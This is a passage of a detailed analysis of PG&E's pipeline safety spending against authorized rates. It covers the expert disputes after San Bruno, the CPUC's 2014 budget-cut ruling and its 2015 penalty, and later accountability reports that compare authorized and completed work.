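Overland's figures have the opposite problem. Its 2009 baseline included $62.4 million for Line 406 and its companion, Line 407, although customers were not yet paying for either line. PG&E fell behind schedule and spent only $20 million on all the surcharge projects that year. Overland found that PG&E's capital spending fell $50 million short in 2009, and the delay accounts for about $42 million of that.

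### The forecast that Overland replaced

In the litigation forecast, PG&E expected to spend only $100 million in 2010, after two years of heavy spending. It actually spent $193 million. Overland rejected the 2010 figure as unreasonable and instead used a $190 million forecast that PG&E had prepared in March 2010 for its next rate case. By that forecast, PG&E appeared to have spent almost exactly what it should have.

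Harpster argued that the switch was fair to PG&E because it created no shortfall in 2010. He added that the old forecast had affected prices for only about half a year, while the new one would affect them for about four years. His first point holds for 2010 alone, but under the old forecast PG&E would have spent $93 million more than its baseline that year, and the excess would have offset shortfalls in other years. With the March 2007 forecast as the baseline for 2008 through 2010, PG&E spent $38 million more than planned over those three years, and Overland's fourteen-year shortfall drops from $117 million to about $27 million.

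The 2007 baseline also depended on the choice of method. For 2006, Overland had raised the 2005 figure by 1.89 percent, the growth rate of the revenue in the third accord. For 2007, it switched to the litigation forecast of $153 million. PG&E objected that this amount was not in the 2007 rates. Harpster agreed, but said that PG&E's later prices reflected it. Under the 2006 method, the 2007 baseline would have been about $116 million, compared with actual spending of $158 million.

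Reversing both substitutions turns the fourteen-year shortfall into an excess of about $11 million. PG&E wrote the 2007 and 2010 forecasts during the same years that Overland used them to assess. By then the company knew much of what it would spend, so the forecasts were bound to be close to actual spending and could not show that it was exceeding an earlier plan. Harpster had a reason for each substitution, but the conclusion that PG&E underspent on capital over the whole period depends on them.

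O'Loughlin's $262 million excess is no more reliable. He assumed that investment must rise in line with prices, even in years when PG&E had given the CPUC a detailed plan to do much more. His assumption also lowered depreciation from 2.80 percent of original cost in 2005 to 2.60 percent in 2010, although the fourth accord required PG&E to keep its depreciation method unchanged. Correcting this second flaw would add only about $15 million to his baseline for 2008 through 2010.

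### Corrections that made the shortfall larger

Harpster accepted four of O'Loughlin's criticisms of the capital baseline. He added equipment that the gas business shared with the rest of PG&E, because the company confirmed that the actual figures already included it. He adopted O'Loughlin's treatment of pollution controls, which lowered the baseline by $21.6 million. He also converted the 2004 amount from 2001 prices to 2004 prices and used a slightly lower growth rate for 2006.

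PG&E gained nothing from these changes overall. The audit had originally put the capital shortfall at $95.4 million, and the changes nearly canceled out, leaving it at $94 million in the August version of the rebuttal. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster Errata* (Harpster, 2012) then raised the baseline for 1997 through 2002 by about $23 million, which brought the shortfall to $117 million.

The auditor described the revisions as insignificant, and they did not change his conclusion. But his result grew by more than a fifth after he accepted the other side's corrections, so it was sensitive to details that few readers of the original report could have checked.

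### Operations and maintenance

The dispute over expense involved smaller sums and more separate disagreements. According to Overland's revised figures, PG&E spent $981 million on operating and maintaining its pipelines and storage over the fourteen years, $40 million less than the imputed $1,021 million. O'Loughlin calculated that PG&E spent $993 million, $19 million more than his imputed amount of $974 million.

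In this case the experts disagreed about both sides of the comparison. Of the $59 million between their results, $47 million came from the baseline and about $11 million from what they counted as actual spending:

| Source of the difference | Effect on the gap between the results |
|---|---|
| Baseline for 1997–2002 | $17 million |
| Baseline for 2003 | $13 million |
| Baseline for 2008–2010 | $17 million |
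| Costs of responding to San Bruno | $22 million |
| Fuel for compressors, and minor items | −$10 million |

#### The baselines

About half of the difference for 1997 through 2002 came from an inflation adjustment for one year. The first accord kept overall prices flat in 1997, but Overland still raised the maintenance amount by 2.5 percent. Harpster reasoned that the cost of old equipment falls as it depreciates, so wages can rise while the total stays flat. That is reasonable, but the settlement didn't require the increase, so PG&E's objection has some merit. However, if less of the revenue was for maintenance, more was available for investment. Harpster calculated that dropping the increase would cut imputed maintenance by $8.7 million and raise imputed capital by $21 million.

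PG&E also had a good argument about 2003. The accord for that year only froze prices. A state agency that bought gas service had asked for a study of PG&E's current costs because it suspected the company was earning much more than it should, but the CPUC decided there was no time for one. O'Loughlin reused the 2002 maintenance figure for 2003, while Overland used a higher forecast that PG&E filed in January 2003, five months after the CPUC approved the freeze.

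Harpster objected that O'Loughlin's figure was based on a forecast for 1996 and could not reflect the system PG&E was running in 2003. But the commissioners cannot have relied on a forecast they had not received. Overland's choice is easier to defend for capital, because PG&E's 2004 prices included the planned 2003 investment. An expense forecast for 2003 would not have carried over into later prices in that way.

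For 2008 through 2010, O'Loughlin increased maintenance by the same tiny percentages he applied to equipment. He acknowledged that no working papers for the fourth accord gave growth rates for individual costs. His result also depended on how the parties had arranged the surcharges. If they had put the local projects into the basic price, his method would have allowed $4.3 million more for the same maintenance work in 2010. Overland's use of the litigation forecast is the better choice.

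If we accept PG&E's position on the 1997 increase and on 2003, and Overland's on everything else, the shortfall is about $18 million, or a little under 2 percent of the amount assumed in setting rates.

#### Does the response to San Bruno count?

After the explosion in September 2010, PG&E surveyed its whole transmission system for leaks and began checking the maximum safe pressure of pipelines in populated areas. By the end of the year, it had recorded $21.8 million in expenses for this and related work. O'Loughlin included the money because PG&E had spent it and might otherwise have spent more on other operations. Harpster left it out, arguing that PG&E could not recover these costs from customers because the CPUC's safety staff had concluded that the explosion resulted from violations of safety rules.

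Looking for leaks is safety work by any ordinary definition, but whether it belongs in this comparison depends on the comparison's purpose. The 2010 rates assumed a normal year's maintenance, and the audit was meant to find out whether PG&E had done that work. Money PG&E spent because a pipeline had exploded is poor evidence that it had maintained its pipelines adequately before the explosion.

The $21.8 million also determines O'Loughlin's result. By his figures, PG&E spent about $4 million less than its rates provided from 1997 through 2009. The entire excess he found came in 2010, the year of the explosion.

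O'Loughlin's second argument has some merit. Harpster noted that PG&E's total expense in 2010, including the response, was only $15 million higher than in 2009. He accepted that some of the response money had probably come out of normal work. But he thought PG&E deserved no credit for normal work it had not done, and that uncertainty about the amount should count in customers' favor because PG&E had broken the rules. That principle may be acceptable for setting a penalty, but it does not help measure what PG&E would have spent.

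#### Fuel and marketing

O'Loughlin excluded about $12 million of gas used to run compressors from PG&E's actual spending for 1997 through 2004, because customers had paid for it through a separate charge. But he did not remove it from the authorized amounts, which also included it (by mistake, according to PG&E). Correcting this inconsistency would help PG&E by adding the $12 million to its actual spending.

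He also presented a broader comparison that included the costs of customer records and selling, which added $36 million to the overspending. Much of this was marketing expense that the CPUC had refused to put in rates in 1995 because it judged that customers in general did not benefit. His baseline for marketing was therefore zero until 2004, so every dollar PG&E spent on it counted as overspending. Harpster was right to exclude these costs from a study of pipeline safety.

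#### The years they agreed on

From 2004 through 2007, the experts used almost identical baselines for maintenance because both worked from the 2004 rate case and the detailed figures for 2005. Over those four years, PG&E spent $15 million less than authorized by Overland's calculation and about $17 million less by O'Loughlin's. Both found underspending in every year, and about 5 percent overall. This is stronger evidence of underspending than either expert's total because it doesn't depend on which method the reader prefers.

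### Could higher revenue explain the profits?

O'Loughlin put the business's average return on shareholders' money at 14.6 percent and its surplus revenue at $479.5 million from 1999 through 2010. Overland's revised figures were 14.3 percent and $435 million. If PG&E had not saved money by spending less than its rates assumed, something else must have produced the surplus. O'Loughlin attributed it to sales, calculating that revenue had exceeded the authorized level by $515.5 million, more than the entire surplus.

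Overland put the excess revenue at $244 million. Most of the difference between the two experts' results came from Line 401, which carried Canadian gas from the Oregon border. The first accord phased the cost of the line into the prices that one group of customers paid. O'Loughlin took this to mean that the authorized revenue left out about half of that cost. Harpster showed that prices for other customers, including those sending gas to Southern California, had reflected the full cost from the start. PG&E acknowledged that it could, at least in theory, have recovered the line's full cost.

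The best evidence on this point comes from books of data that PG&E itself gave the other parties during later negotiations, which listed the authorized revenue for each year. For 1999 through 2002, those totals match Overland's to within about $1,000 a year and are $47 million to $63 million a year higher than O'Loughlin's. His explanation of the surplus therefore fails, because with the full cost of Line 401 and some smaller items restored, higher revenue accounts for only about half of the surplus he calculated. Lower costs of some kind must account for the rest.

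Overland's revenue figures also have weaknesses. For 2003, it treated the $453 million that PG&E had collected in 2002 as the authorized amount, while PG&E's data books gave $430 million. O'Loughlin was right that Overland's baselines for 2008 through 2010 were inconsistent, because it compared spending with the litigation forecast but revenue with the smaller settlement. If it had used the forecast for both, the excess revenue in those three years would have been about $66 million instead of $137 million.

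### What either total can prove about safety

PG&E also made an argument that did not depend on O'Loughlin's calculations. Even if Harpster's totals were right, it said, the staff had not proved a shortfall in safety-related costs, and the CPUC could not reasonably draw any conclusion from the difference between actual spending and an imputed estimate. The legal merits of this argument were for the judge in the investigation to decide.

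The first half of the argument is sound as a criticism of the evidence. The capital totals covered the whole transmission and storage business, which invested in growth as well as safety. In September 2002, for example, PG&E completed a $36.4 million project to increase the capacity of Line 401. A company could exceed its authorized capital by building such projects while falling behind on replacing old pipe. The same criticism applies to O'Loughlin's result, because an overall excess of $262 million would not have shown that PG&E spent enough on safety either.

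An imputed estimate can support a conclusion when different reasonable methods give the same answer, as they did for maintenance from 2004 through 2007. For capital spending after 2004, the answer changes from a shortfall to an excess depending on which of PG&E's forecasts the auditor picks for 2007 and 2010. PG&E insisted in its reply brief that O'Loughlin's comparison was reliable and Harpster's was not, but neither expert had a firm enough baseline to support his conclusion about that spending.

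## Did the regulator treat the underspending as a violation?

On September 2, 2014, Mark Wetzell, the CPUC administrative law judge who presided over the San Bruno investigation, ruled that neither expert had shown whether PG&E spent less than its rates assumed. He also ruled that PG&E had broken the law by cutting its pipeline safety budgets from the start of 2008 until the explosion. He judged those cuts by what safe operation required, regardless of what customers had paid for.

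The California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014) lists budget cutting as one of 32 violations. State law counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate offense, and budget cutting accounts for 983 of the 59,255 offenses listed.

### The charge

The CPUC's safety staff brought the charge under section 451 of the Public Utilities Code, which requires a utility to set just and reasonable charges and to provide the service and equipment needed to promote the safety of its customers, employees and the public. The staff argued that PG&E had made its system unreasonably unsafe by continually cutting safety budgets from January 1, 1998. As a result, they said, PG&E replaced old pipe more slowly, spent too little on maintenance and inspection, and employed fewer safety workers. Over the same period, it paid dividends and bonuses and bought back stock.

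PG&E objected that the staff had made this charge only in a brief filed after the hearings. In their original report, from January 2012, the staff had accused management of failing to build a culture that valued safety over profits, and had treated this as one cause of an unsafe condition that lasted from 1956 to 2010. Wetzell ruled that PG&E had received adequate notice, because 36 pages of the report covered safety culture and several chapters of Overland's audit described the budget cuts. In his view, the later brief only narrowed the charge, from 54 years to 13 and from culture in general to budgets.

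### No finding on the authorized amounts

Much of the argument over this charge concerned the experts' competing totals. Wetzell concluded that neither method could support a finding either way for 1997 through 2003 or for 2005 through 2010, because both experts had relied on too many of their own judgments to work out what the settlements allowed. He also noted that the totals covered more than safety. PG&E's accounting system did not separate safety costs from other operation and maintenance costs, and Overland had not separated safety costs in its capital figures for 1997 through 2002.

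For 2004, the one year with a decided rate case, Wetzell noted that, according to the staff, both experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than the CPUC's forecasts for expense and capital combined. He again cautioned about mixing safety with other costs, and he did not include the $70 million in his findings of fact or conclusions of law.

He accepted Overland's estimate of the surplus revenue and formally found that it was at least $435 million. He also made findings about PG&E's dividends, stock purchases and bonuses, including $57 million of bonuses in each of 2008 and 2009, but he did not find that pipeline money had paid for any of them.

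### Why the budget cuts still broke the law

Wetzell asked whether PG&E had decided to spend less than it should have to keep its facilities and practices safe. He supported this approach by citing PG&E's own expert, O'Loughlin, who had testified that the amount a settlement provided and the amount PG&E should have spent were "two independent questions." O'Loughlin had also said that it might have made sense to spend more or less than the settlement amount. Separating the two questions weakened the staff's accounting case, but it also meant PG&E could not defend itself by showing it had spent what its rates assumed. The CPUC had already taken the same view in its 2011 rate decision.

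Wetzell relied on Overland's account of PG&E's budget decisions, which PG&E's witnesses had not rebutted. Besides the cheaper inspections and postponed maintenance, he cited several signs that the company was falling behind. Between 1998 and 2010, it cut the number of unionized maintenance workers on its transmission system by about 27 percent, from a peak of 302 to 220. From 2001 to 2006, it repaired most or all of the leaks reported on its main long-distance lines, but in 2007, 2009 and 2010 it repaired half or fewer. In October 2009, it suspended corrosion maintenance for the rest of the year so that crews could repair leaks. The backlog of corrective work grew by 54 days, or a third, between 2004 and 2010, even though PG&E issued 46 percent fewer orders for such work.

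PG&E's managers had seen the risk. In a 2007 review they wrote that "long-term reliable operation is jeopardized at the current level of funding." In 2010 they switched more inspections to the cheaper method so they could defer work to 2011 and 2012.

PG&E's inspections can also be compared with those of another California utility, without reference to rates. PG&E knew by February 2004 that Southern California Gas planned to rely mainly on in-line inspection, and to inspect about six times as many miles that way as PG&E. From 2001 to 2010, PG&E used in-line inspection on 181 miles of pipe where a failure would do the most harm, and the cheaper method on 437 miles. Wetzell found that Southern California Gas had used in-line inspection on about 80 percent of its pipe in such places.

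Wetzell took his list of examples from the staff's brief, so the prosecuting side chose them, and some are weak. Several show only that management approved less than a department had asked for. In another, the staff noted that preparing for a 2010 audit had taken two-thirds of the inspection program's time for six months, and presumed understaffing was the reason. The unrepaired leaks, the suspended corrosion work and the written warnings are much stronger evidence.

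Wetzell concluded that the cuts were an unsafe practice and "not just the typical utility exercise of management discretion." He cited a 1960 decision in which the CPUC told the officers and employees of gas utilities to remain conscious of safe practices and of their duty to the public. He did not say how much PG&E should have spent.

The staff did not need to prove that the cuts had caused the explosion, because the case concerned violations of safety law, not the explosion's root cause. They also did not need to prove that PG&E knew it was breaking the law, because Wetzell treated the violations as strict liability offenses, for which a company's state of mind is no defense.

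He shortened the period considerably. The staff had dated the violation from 1998, relying partly on the alleged underspending since 1997, which he had not accepted. Most of the remaining evidence concerned 2008 through 2010. The law allowed a fine of $500 to $20,000 for each offense, so PG&E faced at most $19.7 million for the 983 days of this violation. If the staff had proved the whole period of 4,635 days, the maximum would have been $92.7 million.

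Wetzell dealt separately with the cheaper inspection method, which could not detect faulty seams like the one in San Bruno. He found that PG&E had violated federal rules since December 2004 by not using a method that could, for a total of 2,093 offenses. The staff could prove this violation without showing anything about budgets or rates.

### PG&E's appeal

PG&E appealed on October 2, 2014. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Appeal of the Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014), the company's lawyers challenged the use of section 451, on which 42,500 of the 59,255 offenses depended, and listed the budget violation by number among those that their general arguments would overturn. The appeal contains no separate defense of the budget cuts.

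PG&E first argued that section 451 is a rule about prices. The section appears in an article of the code headed "Rates," and PG&E read it as requiring the CPUC to weigh safety against other considerations when deciding what a utility may charge. Section 768 separately lets the CPUC set safety standards after a hearing. PG&E asked why the legislature would have included that power if section 451 already made every unsafe practice illegal. Wetzell had concluded that a general duty and specific rules could coexist without either being redundant.

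PG&E also complained that section 451 did not make clear what it required. In a related case about pipeline records, the staff first said that the section required "good" engineering practices, then changed this to "best" engineering practices the night before the hearing. By PG&E's count, the CPUC had penalized unsafe conduct under section 451 alone only once before, in 1999. In that case, the CPUC reasoned that utilities could recognize unreasonable conduct from a definition, a standard or a common understanding among themselves.

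Wetzell answered that the staff had based their charges on industry standards or the opinions of qualified experts. This is a good answer for a missing pressure test, which an industry standard had specified, but a weaker one for a budget, because Wetzell cited no standard for how much a pipeline operator should spend. But PG&E's fallback argument, that it could not have known before 1999 that the CPUC would use section 451 this way, does not apply to cuts made in 2008.

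Two of PG&E's other arguments also apply poorly to the budget cuts. The company said that if it had asked for enough money to pursue safety at all costs, the CPUC might have refused to make customers pay for "gold-plating." But Wetzell found that PG&E could not identify any request for transmission pipeline safety improvements that the CPUC had denied. PG&E also accused him of judging by hindsight. That objection has some merit where he faulted the company over defective pipe it did not know it had, but its managers wrote their warnings about funding before the explosion.

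Published totals suggest that the CPUC kept the budget violation in its final decision on these violations, D.15-04-023, issued in April 2015. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *PG&E Fined $1.4 Billion for San Bruno Explosion* (2014), the judges in this and two related investigations had found 3,798 violations lasting a combined 18,447,803 days. A March 2015 draft of the penalty decision reduced the violations to 2,425 but left the number of days unchanged. Dropping the budget violation should have lowered the total by 983 days. The unchanged total is not proof, partly because the commissioners had not yet voted.

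### What the $1.6 billion punished

The commissioners voted on April 9, 2015. The judges had proposed a penalty of $1.4 billion, mostly as a fine, but the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, proposed a larger penalty with a smaller fine, and the CPUC adopted his version. The California Public Utilities Commission (2015) divided it as follows:

| Part of the penalty | Judges' proposal | Picker's version |
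|---|---|---|
| Pipeline safety work paid for by shareholders | None | $850 million |
| Refund to gas customers as a bill credit | $400 million | $400 million |
| Fine paid to the state | $950 million | $300 million |
| More than 75 other safety measures | About $50 million | About $50 million |

Picker wanted a large part of the penalty to make the pipelines safer, while the fine would punish PG&E and deter similar conduct. He recognized that other bodies, including the National Transportation Safety Board, might already have ordered some of the 75 measures, so PG&E had 60 days to identify any overlap and give a timetable. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that he asked at the meeting whether PG&E was simply too large to succeed at safety. PG&E said it did not expect to appeal, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*.

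Very little of this penalty concerned spending. Of the 2,425 violations, 2,360 (97 percent) were for failing to maintain and operate pipelines at the correct class, a federal category based on how many people live nearby. The California Public Utilities Commission counted these in a related decision. The other 65 came from the San Bruno and record-keeping cases, and only one of them was for cutting budgets. Measured in days, budget cutting made up about 1/19,000 of the total.

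None of the four parts was a repayment of unspent safety money. The CPUC took the $400 million refund out of revenue it had approved in December 2012 for repairing the pipeline system after the explosion. The refund is easy to confuse with the $435 million of surplus revenue that Wetzell had found, because the amounts are close. Picker justified the refund as compensation for a breach of trust between a monopoly and its customers.

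The penalty decision mentions the spending in passing, in a list of PG&E's failings. The CPUC wrote that "PG&E deferred some needed pipeline integrity investments" even though it had authorized the company to recover the cost of gas transmission safety investments in rates. This does not contradict Wetzell, since a company can postpone projects funded by its rates and still spend as much as authorized in total. The sentence does not give an amount or identify the investments.

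### Checking that PG&E spent the $850 million

The $850 million was itself a commitment to future spending, so someone would have to check whether the money was spent as intended. Unlike Overland and O'Loughlin, that person would have the intended amounts in writing.

The penalty decision required PG&E to set up a special account and report on it by May 1 each year. PG&E's *Information-Only Submittal Regarding $850 Million Shareholder Penalty Annual Accounting Report* (2021) describes the rules. At most $161.5 million could go to expense, and the remaining $688.5 million was for capital. PG&E could count only spending on programs the CPUC had approved as safety-related, and only up to the authorized amount for each. If the CPUC authorized $10 million for a capital program and PG&E spent $12 million, only $10 million counted. If PG&E spent $7 million, it still owed $3 million. Any expense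 money left at the end of 2018 moved to capital, but unspent capital could not move to expense.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) left the choice of programs to PG&E's next rate case for gas transmission and storage, which covered 2015 through 2018. In June 2016 it set an interim revenue requirement. In December it settled the list of programs and adjusted the revenue requirement to remove the shareholders' share. The largest item was $236 million for replacing old pipe. Another $101 million of expense went to hydrostatic testing, in which a crew fills a pipe with water at high pressure to see whether it holds.

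The CPUC also kept the new equipment out of the rate base, so customers would never pay depreciation or a return on it. With the 8 percent return and 3 percent depreciation used in the earlier example, $688.5 million of equipment would have cost customers about $76 million in its first full year. PG&E had to ask the Internal Revenue Service whether excluding the equipment complied with federal tax rules.

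These rules kept customers from paying for the programs, but they did not guarantee any additional safety work. PG&E had proposed the programs in its rate case, and the CPUC had found them worth funding. Without the penalty, customers would have paid for the same work.

PG&E reported that by the end of 2018 it had met its whole expense obligation, with the help of the transfer rule. It had spent $10.3 million less than required on casings, the outer pipes that protect a pipeline where it passes under a road or railway, and the rule let it move that sum to capital. It had met its capital obligation on 15 of 21 programs. About $30 million of the obligation remained on the other six, which included pipeline crossings of earthquake faults, crossings of water and levees, and work against internal corrosion.

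In March 2019, PG&E asked the CPUC to let it count other work toward the $30 million, because it had spent more than the authorized amounts on other approved safety programs. PG&E may have met the commitment in total spending, but not program by program. Allowing the substitution would mean PG&E could neglect the fault crossings and still meet the commitment, but refusing it would hold PG&E to a forecast that might have gone out of date, which was the reason the CPUC had given in 2011 for leaving managers some freedom. The CPUC denied the request in 2020 without deciding whether PG&E could substitute other work, ruling that PG&E should raise that question in another proceeding.

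PG&E then said it had no authority to record more capital spending in the account from 2019 through 2022, and planned to propose a solution in its next general rate case. In April 2021, six years after the penalty, the $30 million was still outstanding. Customers were not paying for it, because the CPUC had already removed the full $850 million from rates. It is impossible to tell from the balance alone whether PG&E had left work undone or had saved money on it.

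Other parties in the penalty case had asked for an independent monitor, but the CPUC refused. PG&E prepared the yearly reports itself and filed them for information only, so other parties could not formally protest them. The CPUC's acceptance of such a report may mean little. In April 2021, PG&E's cover letter said that it was reporting on 2020, but the attached report was for 2019 and dated May 1, 2020. CPUC staff marked the filing as accepted and made no changes. The mistake probably did no harm, since PG&E was no longer recording new spending in the account.

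## What do yearly spending comparisons show?

PG&E's reports on the $850 million penalty covered money that its shareholders owed. For safety work that customers pay for, the company files a longer report each year that compares its actual spending with the authorized amounts and explains the larger differences. PG&E still has to impute many of the authorized amounts, but it now does so within months of a rate decision, whereas Overland and O'Loughlin were looking back over fourteen years.

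These reports clearly show which programs got far less money than the CPUC assumed, but they give much less information about where the money went instead. The company-wide totals are not very informative, because overspending on one kind of work cancels out underspending on another. Counts of the work done are more useful, and in several programs they contradict the dollar figures.

### How the reports became routine

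According to a CPUC history, PG&E's reports began with the 2011 rate decision and changed form in 2017 under a later settlement. The CPUC's December 2014 *Decision Incorporating a Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework into the Rate Case Plan* (D.14-12-025) laid out plans for two yearly reports for the large energy utilities. One, the Risk Spending Accountability Report, would compare projected and actual spending on work to reduce risk. The other would compare the projected and actual benefits of that work.

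Utilities file only the first report. The CPUC repeatedly postponed the second, which was still a staff proposal when Cal Advocates commented on it in February 2026 (Public Advocates Office, 2026). Cal Advocates pointed out that spending figures alone cannot show how much risk a utility has removed. Commission staff had conceded much the same in a workshop paper, CPUC's *R.20-07-013, Phase 4, Workshop #3* (2024), which described accountability for risk reduction as "still missing" from the framework.

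In February 2016 the CPUC also told its Energy Division to review the utilities' safety spending. The staff published a full report on PG&E that October and one on Southern California Edison in May 2017, then switched to shorter compliance letters that comment on the utility's own report. The CPUC lists no staff response to PG&E's reports for 2017 or 2018.

A 2019 decision, D.19-04-020, settled which differences a utility must explain. The limits apply to each program that concerns safety, reliability or maintenance:

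| What differs from the authorized level | A utility must explain a difference of |
|---|---|
| Expense | $10 million or more, or 20 percent or more if that is at least $5 million |
| Capital spending | $20 million or more, or 20 percent or more if that is at least $10 million |
| Units of work | 20 percent or more |

A capital program with $9 million authorized could therefore go unfunded without crossing either dollar limit. Some of these cases still require an explanation under the rule on work units. In 2023, for example, PG&E had to explain why it left 7,608 LED streetlights uninstalled, even though the value of that work, $6.8 million, was too small to require an explanation on its own.

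In 2022, the CPUC added more detailed requirements in D.22-10-002. A utility must now explain why a program has no work units, identify the assumption behind a mistaken forecast, and state how much cost it moved between accounting codes. If it spends less than 5 percent of a program's authorized amount, it must mark the program as canceled or deferred, or explain why it is neither. It must also keep running totals over the rate period and state whether it expects to finish each program. Starting with the reports for 2023, utilities must include all their rate case spending, but they need not explain differences in programs unrelated to safety, reliability or maintenance.

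The utility should file by April 30. Other parties then have until July 21 to comment, and the Energy Division has until October 31 to finish its review. PG&E has filed its latest reports late, with the division's staff's permission. It filed its report for 2024 on July 28, 2025, and the staff finished their review on December 8. By then PG&E had already applied for its next rates, which start in 2027.

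### A 1 percent shortfall

The October 2016 staff report covered PG&E's safety-related spending in 2014 and 2015. Over the two years, PG&E spent $70 million, or 1 percent, less than the $8.058 billion the CPUC had authorized. It underspent by $351 million in 2014 and overspent by $281 million in 2015.

PG&E could still recover about $172 million of the overspending from customers, because it had recorded that amount in a two-way balancing account or a memorandum account for catastrophic events. If a utility skips $10 million of inspections and spends an extra $10 million on storm repairs that customers will later reimburse, its total spending matches the authorized amount, yet its shareholders are $10 million better off. When the staff of the California Public Utilities Commission excluded the recoverable spending, the shortfall grew to $242 million, or 3 percent.

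Individual categories strayed much further from the authorized amounts, here in millions of dollars:

| Category | Year | Authorized | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric mapping and records (expense) | 2014 | 31.4 | 3.5 | −89% |
| Gas pipeline replacement (capital) | 2014 | 304.0 | 188.2 | −38% |
| Gas pipeline replacement (capital) | 2015 | 262.4 | 235.6 | −10% |
| Maintenance at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant (expense) | 2015 | 188.3 | 149.5 | −21% |
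| Major electrical emergencies (capital) | 2015 | 42.3 | 128.7 | +204% |

In 2014, PG&E spent about $28 million less than authorized on electric mapping. According to the staff's summary, it spent $6.4 million, or 80 percent, less than authorized in 2015. The $6.4 million is more likely the amount PG&E spent, because a shortfall of that size would mean that only $8 million was authorized, about a quarter of the 2014 amount.

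PG&E blamed the overall pattern on the late rate decision and on the formula for capital spending, which led it to spread its work more evenly across the years. It gave more specific reasons for individual categories, and these vary in quality.

The explanation for Diablo Canyon is the best supported. The 2014 amount included $37.7 million for a second refueling shutdown. The CPUC raised that amount by 2.8 percent for 2015, so it still included about $38.8 million for a second shutdown, although the plant had only one that year. PG&E's shortfall in this category was also $38.8 million, so it very likely skipped no maintenance.

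PG&E said that in 2014 it began replacing certain leaking gas service lines, the small pipes that run to individual buildings, instead of repairing them. It paid for this with money meant for replacing the larger mains. Over the two years, spending in the category that includes service lines was about $90 million above the authorized amount. But spending on pipeline replacement was $143 million below its authorized amount, so the new policy accounts for less than two-thirds of the gap. Total capital spending on the local gas system was $117 million below the authorized amount.

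PG&E said electric mapping had cost less than expected because of new technology. The company had also rescheduled some records projects, and the spending total does not separate the savings from the delayed work. Gas mapping spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. The CPUC had called gas mapping a safety priority and approved nearly all of PG&E's request, but the company spent only 43 percent of the authorized amount in 2014 and 44 percent in 2015. It then forecast about the same level of spending for 2016 and 2017. Either PG&E had requested more than twice what the work needed, or it had settled for less mapping than it had told the CPUC was necessary.

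### Counting the work

The later reports can sometimes resolve such questions because they show how many poles, miles or repairs the CPUC assumed and how many the utility completed.

PG&E filed its report for 2023 on May 31, 2024 and corrected it on June 17, because it had printed the table of electric distribution expenses twice and left out the table of capital programs. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's (U39M) Amendment to the 2023 Risk Spending* (2024) also explains that PG&E's rate decision had again come late. The CPUC issued the decision in November 2023, after PG&E had planned all of that year's work and done much of it.

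Cal Advocates objected in August. The Public Advocates Office (2024) picked out five electrical programs in which PG&E had left authorized work undone both in 2023 and in the previous rate period:

| Program | Work undone, 2020–22 | Spending, 2020–22 | Work undone, 2023 | Spending, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing overhead conductor (the wires that carry the current) | 68% | Below authorized | 64% | Below authorized |
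| Testing wooden poles for decay | 15% | Above | 55% | Above |
| Inspecting underground manholes | 51% | Below | 100% | Below |
| General underground repairs | 20% | Above | 20% | Below |
| Repairs to critical underground equipment | 40% | Above | 41% | Below |

From 2020 to 2022, PG&E spent more than its rates assumed on three of the five programs but did not finish the work. Anyone who checked only spending would have passed all three programs. The most extreme case was pole testing in 2023, when PG&E spent more than the authorized amount but completed only 45 percent of the authorized inspections. Each inspection therefore cost, on average, more than twice what the CPUC had assumed.

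In 2023, PG&E left 47 circuit-miles of overhead conductor unreplaced, which was 64 percent of the planned work, and left about 65 percent of the $43 million unspent. The cost per mile was therefore close to the forecast, and PG&E underspent because it replaced less wire, not because it replaced wire more cheaply.

Work units are a limited check. PG&E reports none for power plants, information technology, customer service or emergency repairs. It says dams and tunnels differ too much from one another to count this way. Work units also don't measure risk, because a mile of sound wire in a wet valley counts the same as a mile of corroded wire above a school.

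### Where did the unspent money go?

Cal Advocates labeled the shortfalls in these programs "funds not accounted for." It used the phrase for ordinary underspending within a program, although the words suggest missing money, and its charts of the same figures are titled "underspends." It left the CPUC to determine why each program had fallen short.

It also counted 16 capital programs on the electric distribution system that PG&E had left unfinished in 2023, although its list names only 15. It calculated that PG&E had diverted about $155 million from them. PG&E did not deny moving resources. It told Cal Advocates that it had needed more than forecast for connecting new customers, repairs promised in its wildfire mitigation plan, emergency replacements, and substations. It expected these demands to continue through the end of the rate period in 2026.

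Cal Advocates asked PG&E why it had requested $43 million for conductor replacement if it considered the program a low priority. PG&E answered that it had prepared the request in 2021 using the best information it had then. It could not say when the priority changed. It also could not match each dollar taken from one program with a dollar added to another, because managers move money from a group of programs that can release it to a group that needs more. The yearly reports therefore have the same problem that caused attempts to trace PG&E's pipeline money after San Bruno to fail.

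PG&E's decision to move money out of the conductor program is defensible on safety grounds. The program covers areas outside the districts where the CPUC considers the fire threat high, and PG&E said it had moved the money to rebuilding lines inside those districts, where a fallen wire is more likely to start a catastrophic fire. But this argument does not justify all the unfinished work. PG&E inspected no manholes in 2022, said it would continue such inspections in the next rate period, and then inspected none in 2023, citing other priorities in the same accounting category.

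In another case, PG&E identified 123 miles of old gas pipeline in 2019 that were at high risk from a combination of construction defects and land movement. By the end of 2023 it had replaced or otherwise dealt with almost 99 miles. It completed only about a fifth of a mile of that in the last two of those years, and at that pace the rest would take more than two centuries.

Cal Advocates asked PG&E for a plan and timeline for completing 40 programs. PG&E objected that such plans were outside the scope of the report. The CPUC had indeed rejected Cal Advocates' proposal to require them in 2022, reasoning that running totals and a statement on completion would cover two key parts of what the office wanted. After the two sides met in August 2024, PG&E added that program managers "did not identify any specific action plans" for reaching the authorized levels by 2026. It said that it might still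 catch up on some programs and that later reports would show its progress.

What yearly spending comparisons show depends on how PG&E fills them in. The company marked general underground repairs as "Proceeding as Planned" in a year when it left a fifth of them undone, so readers could not tell from the label whether the repairs would get done. When Cal Advocates questioned the label, PG&E replied that it could not predict whether its spending over the whole period would be above or below the authorized amount.

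### One more year of unreplaced wire

In 2024 PG&E spent $4.9 million of the $46.9 million authorized for conductor replacement. The Public Advocates Office (2025) noted that this was the fifth year in a row that the program had underspent. The cumulative shortfall for 2020 through 2024 was $143 million. The office reported $101 million because it left 2024 out of the sum, though it listed all five yearly figures in a footnote.

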